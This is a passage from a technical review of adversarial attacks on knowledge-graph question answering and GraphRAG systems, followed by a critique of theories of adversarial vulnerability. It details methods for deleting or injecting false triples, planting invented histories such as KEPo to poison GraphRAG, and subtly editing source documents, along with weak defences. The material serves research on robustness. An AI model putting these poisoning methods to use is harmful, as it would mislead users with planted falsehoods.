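In the reasoning stage, a graph neural network turns the question into vectors that control how much weight each relation gets. It passes information along the links, from Bachelet through "nationality" to Chile and through "languages spoken" to Spanish. A language model then receives the best candidates, or the triples that lead to them, and writes the answer. GraphRAG, a form of retrieval-augmented generation, adds an earlier stage in which a language model builds the graph from documents.

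| Stage | Normal result | How an attacker could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Building the graph | (Chile, languages spoken, Spanish) | Edit a document about Chile |
| Storing the graph | The same triple | Delete it, or add (Chile, languages spoken, Italian) |
| Entity linking | Michelle Bachelet | Mention a second person in the question |
| Subgraph retrieval | Triples about Bachelet and Chile | Add false triples near Bachelet |
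| Reasoning | Bachelet → Chile → Spanish | Reword or reorder the question |
| Answer generation | "Spanish" | Supply a false chain as convincing as the true one |

A model can reason correctly and still give a wrong answer if its graph contains a false fact. If an attacker replaces Spanish with Italian in the graph, a careful person who had only that graph would also answer "Italian". If the attacker leaves the graph unchanged and rewords the question without changing its meaning, the same person would answer "Spanish", so a system that changes its answer has made a mistake. Only this second kind of failure resembles an evasion attack on an image classifier, in which the altered picture still shows the same object.

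Researchers usually call edits to the graph or its documents "poisoning". In the strict sense, poisoning requires retraining a model on the edited data, which none of the experiments below involve.

### Rewording the question

Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, attacked GNN-RAG, a system with the four stages above. They had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rewrite each question in two ways. Compositional restructuring reverses the order of the reasoning, adds a true but unnecessary condition, or uses another name for an intermediate entity. A relation synonym swap changes only the words for the relation, such as replacing "played" with "portrayed". Each rewrite had to be fluent, stay close in meaning to the original, and have the same answer in Freebase. The attacker submits one rewrite without looking for the most harmful wording, so the test is milder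 than TextFooler, which searches for damaging synonyms.

The questions came from two benchmarks based on Freebase. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) has 3,531 test questions that require two to four links, and WebQSP has 1,639 that require one or two. Kumar and Mishra also gave the reasoning network each reworded question together with the subgraph for the original question, to find out where failures begin. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

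| Test | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 52.9 | 74.3 |
| Restructured, all stages run again | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Relation synonyms, all stages run again | 20.31 | 50.95 |
| Restructured, original subgraph | 52.76 | 69.74 |
| Relation synonyms, original subgraph | 51.69 | 70.59 |

Kumar and Mishra attribute 52.08 of the 52.22 points lost on restructured CWQ questions to subgraph retrieval. They report that the correct answer was in 74% of the retrieved subgraphs, but argue that the network could not reach it because PageRank had selected paths that suited the original order of reasoning.

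This explanation conflicts with their own test. The reasoning network did well when it received the restructured question with the original question's subgraph, even though that subgraph suited the original order just as closely. Restructuring also should not have changed the retrieved triples much, because the linker chose the same top entity for 97.5% of the CWQ questions and plain PageRank ignores the other words.

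The system also seems to have failed on questions that nobody had reworded. Kumar and Mishra used the original question when a rewrite failed the quality checks, which happened for 13.4% of the CWQ questions, or about 470. At its normal accuracy of 52.9%, the system should have answered about 250 of these correctly, but it answered only 24 of all 3,531 questions correctly. On WebQSP, it should have answered more than 110 of about 150 unchanged questions correctly, but it answered only 8 correctly in the whole dataset. These gaps are probably too large to be explained by the unchanged questions being harder than average.

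Part of the loss probably comes from a difference in the starting entities. The baseline appears to use the correct entities from the benchmark's annotations, while the attacked runs use the linker's guesses. The linker found a correct entity for only 57.4% of the unaltered CWQ questions. Kumar and Mishra attribute the loss under synonym swaps to this difference. In another table, they report 15.38% for restructured CWQ questions with what looks like the same linker and the same plain PageRank that scored 0.68%. Without a score for the original questions with the linker's entities, we can't tell how much of the loss came from the rewording.

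The tests with the original subgraph are more informative. After restructuring, the reasoning network lost 0.1 points on CWQ and 4.6 on WebQSP, while another network, NSM, lost 0.9 and 10.9. These are real failures on equivalent questions, but they are much smaller than the headline result.

Kumar and Mishra also made a fairer comparison on MetaQA, a set of questions about films, by running the same stages on the original and reworded questions. Retrieval in this test takes the neighbourhood of the linked entity and doesn't use PageRank. With an automatic linker, restructuring the questions lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points. A looser paraphrase of the relation lowered it by 12.1 points on questions that require two links, but Kumar and Mishra say this rewrite was not checked against the graph, so it may have changed some of the correct answers. Mentioning a distracting entity lowered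 accuracy by 8.3 points, compared with 0.3 when the system received the correct entity. Those failures therefore begin at entity linking, where the linker matched the distractor's longer name.

Systems with other designs gave mixed results. GMT-KBQA, which translates the question into a formal query, fell from 36.9% to 31.9% on reordered CWQ questions but lost no accuracy on WebQSP. Adding an entity to the question halved its CWQ score. ExplaiGNN, which answers a series of questions in conversation, doesn't use PageRank either, but it fell from 33.9% to 9.8% under restructuring. Its retrieval for each question depends on earlier ones, so Kumar and Mishra suggest that one error can lead to more errors in the rest of the conversation.

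### Deleting the facts behind an answer

*LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) attacks MST5, a system that translates questions from several languages into SPARQL, a language for searching graphs. A database then runs the query on DBpedia or Wikidata. The attack deletes triples from the graph and leaves the question unchanged.

The attacker first runs the query to find the correct answer, then collects the triples that contain this answer and use a relation from the query. For the Bachelet question, these would include (Chile, languages spoken, Spanish). The attacker deletes these triples, up to a fixed number, and asks the question again. Pokharel and colleagues kept 208 of 486 questions, removing those that lacked a valid query and answer or whose answer was not an entity, such as a date. They counted an attack as successful if the system gave a different answer, but not if it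 gave no answer.

| Triples deleted, at most | Success on DBpedia (%) | Success on Wikidata (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.9 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 31.1 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 33.3 | 11.4 |
| 9 | 25.6 | 9.9 |
| 11 | 23.1 | 8.9 |

If empty answers also count as successes, the attack succeeded on about 70% of the DBpedia questions and 60% of the Wikidata questions. Larger budgets produced more empty answers, which explains why the success rate excluding them fell after seven deletions. Pokharel and colleagues attribute Wikidata's greater resistance partly to its redundancy, since other triples can still support an answer.

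They found that most successful attacks involved comparisons, several conditions at once or indirect relationships, and took this as evidence that the system reasons poorly. But the database follows the query exactly. If the question asks for a country's longest river and the attacker deletes the fact linking that river to the country, the second-longest river is the correct answer for the altered graph. An empty answer is also correct when the only supporting fact is missing. The experiment therefore measures how much the answers depend on a few triples, and is weak evidence about the translation model's reasoning.

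The deletions had little effect on a set of untargeted questions, where the F1 score stayed at 0.978 or higher with up to seven deletions. Pokharel and colleagues do not give results by language. A deleted triple is missing no matter which language the user writes in, so the attack should affect every language that MST5 translates into the same query. This would happen because the languages share one graph, and would not show that the model represents them similarly.

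### Completing a false chain

Zhao and colleagues designed an attack that adds false triples to a knowledge graph from which a system retrieves triples for a language model. The attacker can see the graph and the question but not the correct answer or the model's parameters. They can't delete triples, and can add only triples made from existing entities and relations.

First, GPT-4 suggests five plausible wrong answers, which the attacker matches to entities in the graph. Another language model, trained on the graph, predicts which chain of relations $(r_1, \ldots, r_l)$ would answer the question. The attacker follows true triples along all but the last relation, reaches an entity $e_{l-1}$, and adds

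$$(e_{l-1},\; r_l,\; \hat{a})$$

where $\hat{a}$ is a wrong answer. In the Bachelet example, the true triple (Bachelet, nationality, Chile) leads to Chile, and one added triple, (Chile, languages spoken, Italian), completes the false chain. If the graph has no suitable true path, the attacker adds a complete chain through a randomly chosen entity.

Zhao and colleagues attacked four systems on WebQSP and CWQ. RoG and GCR retrieve chains of triples, while SubgraphRAG and G-retriever retrieve larger pieces of the graph. The attack's budget is four triples per wrong answer, or 20 per question, and the part of Freebase that comes with each question has about 4,200 triples on average. As a control, they added 20 random triples about the entity in the question. Exact match requires the complete set of answers to be right.

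| Benchmark | System | Hits@1, unaltered | Hits@1, random triples | Hits@1, attack | Exact match, unaltered | Exact match, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | RoG | 79.6 | 77.3 | 48.5 | 45.8 | 8.9 |
| WebQSP | GCR | 78.5 | 78.0 | 69.1 | 44.3 | 34.5 |
| WebQSP | G-retriever | 64.5 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 31.9 | 25.9 |
| WebQSP | SubgraphRAG | 76.7 | 76.3 | 66.2 | 51.3 | 27.5 |
| CWQ | RoG | 56.9 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 47.2 | 26.7 |
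| CWQ | GCR | 53.0 | 51.2 | 47.4 | 36.8 | 31.4 |
| CWQ | SubgraphRAG | 53.9 | 51.5 | 46.3 | 41.6 | 32.9 |

The random triples did much less harm, so the damage depends on which triples the attacker adds. RoG lost the most, probably in part because the attacker used RoG's own model to predict the chains. Zhao and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker never observes the deployed system, but using RoG's model gives the attacker an unusually good surrogate for RoG. The other systems' losses of 5 to 11 points in Hits@1 better indicate what an attacker could do without the target system's own model.

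The fall in exact match also makes the attack look more complete than it was. On WebQSP, RoG's exact match fell by 81%, but its answers still included at least one correct answer for 75.6% of questions, down from 85.9%. The attack often added wrong answers without removing all the right ones. In the original version of the Bachelet question, RoG's answer went from "Spanish" to a list containing Italian, German, French and Spanish. Countries can have several languages, so a person who trusted the altered graph might well give a similar list.

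At least one false triple appeared in the retrieved material for more than 90% of questions. The generating model then rejected some of them. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG used a false answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved one. A model can reject false triples by relying on what it learned in training, but that makes the graph less useful for facts it did not learn in training.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the model that writes RoG's answers. The attack lowered Hits@1 on WebQSP from 61.4% to 32.5% with GPT-4 and from 67.0% to 37.7% with a DeepSeek model from March 2025. A stronger generator therefore did not prevent the drop, although newer models might do better. Zhao and colleagues did not test a defence.

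### How GraphRAG weakens ordinary text poisoning

In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, the language model reads passages that a search program finds. The PoisonedRAG attack plants a passage with two parts. One resembles the expected question, so that the search ranks the passage highly, and the other gives the model the attacker's answer.

GraphRAG restructures the planted text before retrieval. It cuts documents into chunks, extracts triples from each chunk and merges them into one graph. It then groups closely linked entities into communities and summarizes each one. A global search retrieves these summaries, while a local search retrieves individual entities and links.

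*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this process weakens older attacks. Text that imitates a question or hides an instruction to the model contains few facts to extract, so it may never enter the graph. The false claim itself may survive, but only as a small community with few links to the rest of the graph. This community ranks low in retrieval and conflicts with facts already in the graph.

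Chen and colleagues compared attacks on ordinary retrieval and three graph-based systems and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the attacker's claim. The table shows average success rates in per cent over three question sets.

| System and search | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 79.8 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global | 10.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 |
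| Microsoft GraphRAG, local | 40.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| LightRAG, global | 27.2 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| LightRAG, local | 33.1 | 49.1 | 65.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 61.7 |

GragPoison was the first attack designed for GraphRAG. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adding text that creates false relations or strengthens them by repetition, so that one false relation can cause wrong answers to several questions. It outperformed PoisonedRAG on most of the graph-based systems, but these results come from the designers of a rival attack.

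The protection also varies with the set-up. Wen and colleagues report success rates of about 70% for PoisonedRAG on Microsoft GraphRAG, far above either figure in the table. They built each graph from a single document, so the planted text was probably a larger share of the graph and had fewer true communities to compete with.

### Planting a false history

KEPo, the attack by Chen and colleagues, connects the false claim to a true one by inventing a sequence of events. For the Bachelet question, the planted text could start with the true fact that Chileans speak Spanish, describe a fictitious language reform and the earlier events that led to it, and end with a recent report that Chile has adopted Italian. When GraphRAG extracts triples from this text, the false ones attach to the existing entity for Chile, and the dates make the false claim look like the latest update.

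Chen and colleagues justify the design with conditional perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text $Y$ is after a text $X$:

$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

Here $|Y|$ is the length of $Y$ in tokens. For example, a 10-token false claim with a probability of $10^{-20}$ after the true fact has a perplexity of 100. If 10 tokens of invented history with a probability of $10^{-10}$ are inserted between the fact and the claim, and the claim is almost certain after that history, the history and claim together have a perplexity of about 3.2.

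This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the false claim becomes almost certain. Lower perplexity also doesn't by itself raise a text's rank in GraphRAG's search. A test that removed parts of the invented history gives more direct support. On questions about stories, KEPo succeeded in 63.3% of local searches with LightRAG. The rate fell to 45.4% without the path from the background to the true fact, and to 36.6% when the path from the true fact to the false one was also removed.

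The attack needs about 100 words of planted text per question, and longer texts work only slightly better. An attacker with several target questions can also invent relations between the planted texts, so that their triples form a larger community. This raised the average success rates in the table by at most two points.

Chen and colleagues tested three defences on Microsoft GraphRAG, where the KEPo attack had succeeded on 41.6% of the story questions. Rewording users' questions lowered this to 41.3%, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text lowered it to 41.5%, and filtering suspicious passages lowered it to 41.0%. Two of these defences target hidden instructions or copied questions, and KEPo requires neither. Chen and colleagues did not test a more relevant defence, such as checking the source of a surprising new fact or looking for a second source. A person who had read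 only the planted documents would probably accept the newer claim too, so KEPo's success mostly shows that the system accepts claims from its sources with too little checking.

### Changing a few words of a trusted document

Wen and colleagues studied an attacker who can edit existing documents but can't add new ones. Their targeted attack looks for a community where a small edit should have a large effect, using the score

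$$V = \frac{(1 + D)(1 + C)}{\log(1 + T)}$$

$D$ measures the target entity's centrality in the community by its number of links, $C$ measures it by how often the entity lies on the shortest paths between other entities, and $T$ is the length of the community's summary. The attacker then finds the passages that the entity's closest links come from and uses a language model to rewrite the facts or tone of the most influential passages.

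Rewriting one passage succeeded on 55.8% of questions, and rewriting three succeeded on 91.2%. The success rates on three documents ranged from 89.5% to 93.1%, but each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so a single question changes a document's rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the finished graph, yet computing the score requires the graph's communities and summaries. An attacker could build a copy from the same public documents, but the attack would then depend on how closely the copy resembled the real graph.

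Their untargeted attack rewrites pronouns and other references so that GraphRAG no longer links two mentions of the same entity. "She", for example, might become a vaguer phrase that a reader could still connect to Bachelet from context. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms in the style of TextFooler lowered accuracy only to 85% on both.

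If the edits preserve the meaning, this attack is more like image evasion than the other attacks on source text are. A person could still answer questions from the altered document, but the model that extracts triples fails on it. The targeted attack and KEPo instead change the claims in the documents.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Splitting one entity into several should increase the number of entities in the graph, but it fell in all four tests, for example from 347 to 327 for a Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War. The altered graphs shared few links with the originals, but a language model may extract different triples each time it processes the same text. Wen and colleagues don't report how much the graph changes when the software rebuilds it from unaltered text.

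The stated budgets may also be too low. In *The Little Prince*, the targeted attack changed 155 words on average and 48 in the best case, out of a stated total of 94,496. English translations of the book have roughly 17,000 words, so the total is probably a character count. If so, the best case changed about 0.3% of the words, not the reported 0.055%, and the average case changed about 0.9%.

None of the detectors found many of the edits. Wen and colleagues tried a filter for unusual wording, a language model that classified passages as clean or altered, and, for the untargeted attack, a comparison of each passage's meaning before and after editing. The best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of edits found, was 0.13 out of 1. The comparison of meanings also requires the original text, and a defender who has that could list every changed word instead.

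## Proposed common causes of the vulnerability

Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial perturbations, nearly all of them for image classifiers. An explanation that also covered text and graphs would have to account for attacks that change only two words or two links, and for poisoning as well as evasion. Each of the main explanations accounts for part of the evidence, and some attacks on graphs may be explainable without any of them.

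### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to the input $x$, the output becomes

$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

For a linear model, the gradient sign step moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. For 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, the output shifts by 1, although each input contributes only 0.001 on average.

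Random noise of the same size does much less, because the contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.1 and each input moves by 0.01 in a random direction, the typical shift is about 0.03. This fits the early finding that noise hardly affects networks that fail under much smaller, deliberately chosen changes. If this argument is right, simple linear models should also fail, and they do. For example, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong when each pixel was shifted by 0.25.

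Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the ordinary output $w^\top x$ also grows with the number of inputs, so the perturbation's effect doesn't grow relative to it. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling them on 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel. They also created two classes of images that differ only in whether the right half is black or white. A linear classifier learned to use only the right half, and any perturbation that changed its answer visibly turned that half grey or reversed its colour. Linearity in many dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial perturbations.

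Their own explanation is that a classifier can separate the classes with a boundary that runs very close to the data. Suppose that one input, $x_1$, is about 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, while another input, $x_2$, always stays within 0.01 of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1 + 50x_2$ labels all the data correctly, because the size of $50x_2$ never exceeds 0.5. But an attacker can change its output by moving $x_2$ by slightly more than 0.02. A classifier that used $x_1$ alone would be just as accurate, and the attacker would have to change $x_1$ by about 1.

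Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption. Many networks divide their input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur calculated where the straight line from an image to its adversarial version crosses from one region to the next. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line of equal length in a random direction. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks were also closer to linear than ordinary ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if too much linearity caused the vulnerability.

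This is strong evidence against the simple version of the argument, though a few images with very small starting gradients could inflate the average relative error. A single gradient step still fools many networks, so the starting gradient must remain a useful guide over the length of that step.

Linearity does even less to explain attacks that change two words or links. If two links each have a weight of 0.1, changing both shifts the output by at most 0.2, however many other links are possible. The attacker can choose the most influential links, but the benefit grows slowly with the number of candidates. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero with an average size of 0.1, the largest of 1,000 is typically about 0.4 and the largest of a million about 0.6. A thousand times as many candidates therefore makes the best single change only about 50% larger, whereas a thousand times as many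 pixels would make the shift from the pixel attack a thousand times larger.

The argument that many tiny changes add up doesn't apply to word swaps, because a swap can change each of the hundreds of numbers in a word's embedding by a large amount. The effects of these larger changes could still add up inside a text model. Linearity helps explain why HotFlip's gradient estimates find damaging swaps, but not why so few swaps are enough.

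### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, blame the data more than the network. For two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the attacker has made the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \, f(x)] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \, y \, f(x + \delta)\right] > 0$$

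Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks learn many features that are useful but fragile, meaning that small perturbations can reverse them, and that adversarial perturbations change those features. Suppose that a faint texture averages 0.02 in pictures of cats and −0.02 in pictures of dogs. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use the texture. An attacker who can change pixels by 0.03 can reverse it, but can't reverse the shape of the ears.

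To test this, they perturbed each training image until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation towards "cat" now had the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with their normal labels. They chose the wrong labels either at random or by a fixed rule that mapped each class to another. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of a larger photo collection.

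| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, wrong labels by fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. To a person, every training label looked wrong, so the new networks must have learned from the perturbations. The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible content consistently points to the wrong class, and a network that learned from that content would score below chance.

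Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way did well on both normal and attacked images. Network design and training method therefore can't fully explain the vulnerability.

In one of several published replies, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear model on the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images using only robust features. It scored 23.5% on the normal test, so some of the original result came from faint traces of robust features in the perturbations. Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but that seems to be the score for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 score is 63.3%. When the labels followed the fixed rule, the same linear model scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, so the leak does not explain the original result under that rule.

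Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and it still did better than chance on the normal test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, suggest that a mediocre network might label green pictures as frogs, and that a second network trained on its mistakes would also connect green with frogs, which is often right. They see the same process in their own experiment. On that reading, perturbing images is one of several ways to pass on a network's cues through wrong labels.

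The strongest reply to a general theory is Nakkiran (2019), *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran computed perturbations that fooled one network but not a group of similar networks. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and almost never fooled a newly trained one. They also contained nothing useful about the new class, so when he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on normal CIFAR-10 images, compared with 23.7% for ordinary PGD perturbations in the same set-up.

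Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features to exploit. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass over the data, but failed under changes of 0.01 once it had memorised the wrong labels.

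Engstrom and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist and say they never claimed otherwise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and describes bugs as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many of the fragile features respond to small parts of features that people also use, such as a cat's whiskers.

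Nakkiran argues that every dataset has fragile features under this definition, because for any robust feature one can define a fragile one that has the same values on the data. Calling a cue "fragile but useful" after an attack has succeeded therefore explains little unless a separate test, such as the relabelling experiment, shows that the cue helps on normal inputs.

A similar, well-known problem in text models is shortcut learning, where a model relies on a cue that works on its training data but isn't a good reason for the answer. For example, if most training pairs that share many words are labeled "entailment", a model can learn to count shared words, which may have happened in Tan and Joty's experiments. The analogy with the image experiment is only partial, because people can see shared words but not the patterns in the images.

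Researchers could repeat the relabelling experiment with text by taking sentences that an attack had moved from "positive" to "negative", labelling them negative, training a new model on them and testing it on ordinary reviews. If the new model learned nothing, the attack had probably found errors specific to the model it targeted. TextFooler's altered IMDB reviews, which fooled a convolutional network but hardly affected BERT, may exploit such errors.

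It is easy to find useful patterns in a knowledge graph that one edit can break, such as the rule that someone who lives in the Netherlands probably speaks Dutch. This rule is a sensible reason for the prediction. It breaks easily because only a few facts support it, not because the model chose a bad cue.

### Distances in many dimensions

Some theories attribute the vulnerability to the number of dimensions alone, through concentration of measure: in many dimensions, most points lie close to the edge of any reasonably large region. Suppose that an input consists of $n$ numbers, each varying independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a classifier mislabels 1% of cases. A theorem guarantees that at least half of all cases lie within 2.33 of a mislabelled one, wherever the errors are. The typical length of an input is $\sqrt{n}$. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10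 photo, which has 3,072 numbers, that is about 55, so a change of roughly 4% of the typical length would be enough to cause an error in at least half of cases.

Real photographs don't follow this distribution, and their pixels are far from independent. The theorem also can't explain why Ilyas and colleagues got such different robustness by training on different versions of the same images, which all had the same number of pixels. It doesn't fit Tanay and Griffin's finding that enlarged digits were no easier to attack, either. Engstrom and colleagues still accept concentration as one possible source of adversarial perturbations.

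There is a similar guarantee for discrete inputs. If a text consists of $n$ independently chosen words and the classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of all texts, the average number of words that an attacker must change is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n \ln(1/\mu)}{2}}$$

With a 1% error rate, this is about 7 words in a 20-word text and 21 words in a 200-word text, so the share falls from about a third to about a tenth. TextFooler also changed a smaller share of the words in long reviews than in short ones, but a long review gives the attacker more words to choose from, which would have the same effect.

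For graphs, the guarantee is too weak to explain the vulnerability. The Chinese graph in DBP15K has 66,469 entities, so each entity has about that many possible links. The formula then gives a limit of 391 changes, while the average entity has fewer than five links. This limit doesn't rule out attacks with two or three changes, but it gives no reason to expect them.

Hubness is a more specific effect of high dimensions that affects any task that matches items by finding the nearest vector. Suppose each embedding has 100 numbers that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance from an ordinary candidate to a query averages 200, but about one candidate in 100 has a vector short enough to average 170 or less. The fit between a particular query and candidate typically changes the squared distance by about 20, so the short vector starts with a large advantage for every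 query. With only a few dimensions, most queries have a candidate very close to them, so this advantage seldom decides the match.

The same thing can happen when a model compares only the directions of vectors, because a vector that points towards the average of all the others is similar to many of them. Both entity alignment and the matching of words across languages have this problem. A common correction lowers the score of candidates that are similar to everything:

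$$\text{score}(x, y) = 2\cos(x, y) - r(x) - r(y)$$

Here $r$ is an item's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in the other set. Suppose a query has a similarity of 0.80 to a hub with $r = 0.7$ and 0.75 to its true match with $r = 0.5$. If we leave out $r(x)$, which is the same for both, the hub scores 0.9 and the true match scores 1.0, so the correction ranks the true match above the hub.

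Hubness can explain why a small movement of an embedding ruins a match, since a hub often ranks just behind the right answer. EAA's density step, which moves entities into crowded regions, may exploit this. But hubness doesn't explain why two edits move an embedding, and it explains little about a classifier with ten labels. Running EAA against an aligner with and without the hubness correction would test how much hubness matters. If hubs cause much of the damage, the correction should recover more accuracy on the attacked graphs than on the clean ones.

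### Features that share directions

A newer explanation starts from the way networks store information. Many interpretability researchers think that a network represents each feature, such as "is in French", as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. A network that stores more features than that must let some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ with length 1, reading feature $j$ from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ gives

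$$\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, \mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{v}_i$$

Under superposition, a feature's reading includes the summed interference from other features that overlap with it. This interference stays small on normal inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.2 and the attacker raises each by 0.05, each adds only 0.01 to the target's reading, but together they add 0.5. The arithmetic resembles the linearity argument, but superposition also predicts which small changes will add up.

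Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, causes adversarial vulnerability. They used small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied the amount of superposition by changing how often the features were active. Such networks store more features in superposition when each feature is active less often. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the ordinary network they examined had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

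Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could test the link in only one direction, from robustness to superposition. They used ResNet18, an image classifier, and trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reproduced the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of non-robust networks, which suggests that robust networks have less superposition. The PGD attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, although the single-step gradient attack hardly changed it.

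Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another reason for the better reproduction, but the theory of Ilyas and colleagues suggests one. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, the network has fewer features to store, and superposition falls as a side effect. The ResNet18 result fits both explanations, so it can't show which one accounts for the robustness.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a task in which the best attack is known in advance. Each input counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A small network squeezes the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If $W_e$ holds the weights into that layer and $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $\mathbf{w}_k$ are the directions it uses to recognise the old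 and new classes, the best perturbation is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (\mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_j)$$

PGD found almost exactly this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about zero. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. The more similarly networks had arranged their features, the better perturbations made for one worked on another.

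The evidence is weaker for real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers and tested whether overlaps between classes predicted how an attack affected classes other than the original and new labels. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions for the 10 classes, but only 0.16 with 10. The narrowest version was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3%. Attacks still succeeded with 10 dimensions, even though overlaps between the class directions explain little about the shape of those attacks. Without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions in use from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

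Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Their main experiments and those of Gorton and Lewis use toy tasks and images, but text and graph models also have plenty of opportunity for superposition. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scores more than 128,000 word pieces from a vector of 4,096 numbers, and an entity alignment model must fit tens of thousands of entities into vectors that are usually much shorter.

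If superposition causes the graph failures, the same edits should do less damage when the embeddings have more dimensions, and some of the damage should affect unrelated entities whose vectors happen to overlap. A test would have to rule out that the larger model had simply learned the graph better. Overlap is also often desirable. For example, two villages in the same county should have similar embeddings.

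### Few neighbours, missing facts and false lessons

Some attacks on graphs have simpler explanations. In a GCN that averages each node with its neighbours, one link has more effect on a node that has few others. For example, if a node and all its neighbours have the value 1, and the attacker links the node to another with the value −1, the node's average falls further when it has fewer neighbours.

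| Neighbours before the attack | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 50/52 = 0.96 | −0.04 |

The attacker would need 17 such links to move the second node as far as one link moves the first. Kipf and Welling's rule also gives less weight to a neighbour that has many links, so an attacker has more effect by choosing a neighbour with few. This sensitivity would exist with one-dimensional embeddings, as in the example, and does not require fragile features or superposition.

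Link prediction follows the same pattern without averaging, which is why WN18 was easier to attack than FB15k. In both tasks, a few facts determine each embedding. In a photograph, by contrast, thousands of pixels contribute and usually no single one matters much. Text lies in between, since one word may be a twentieth of a short review or a two-hundredth of a long one.

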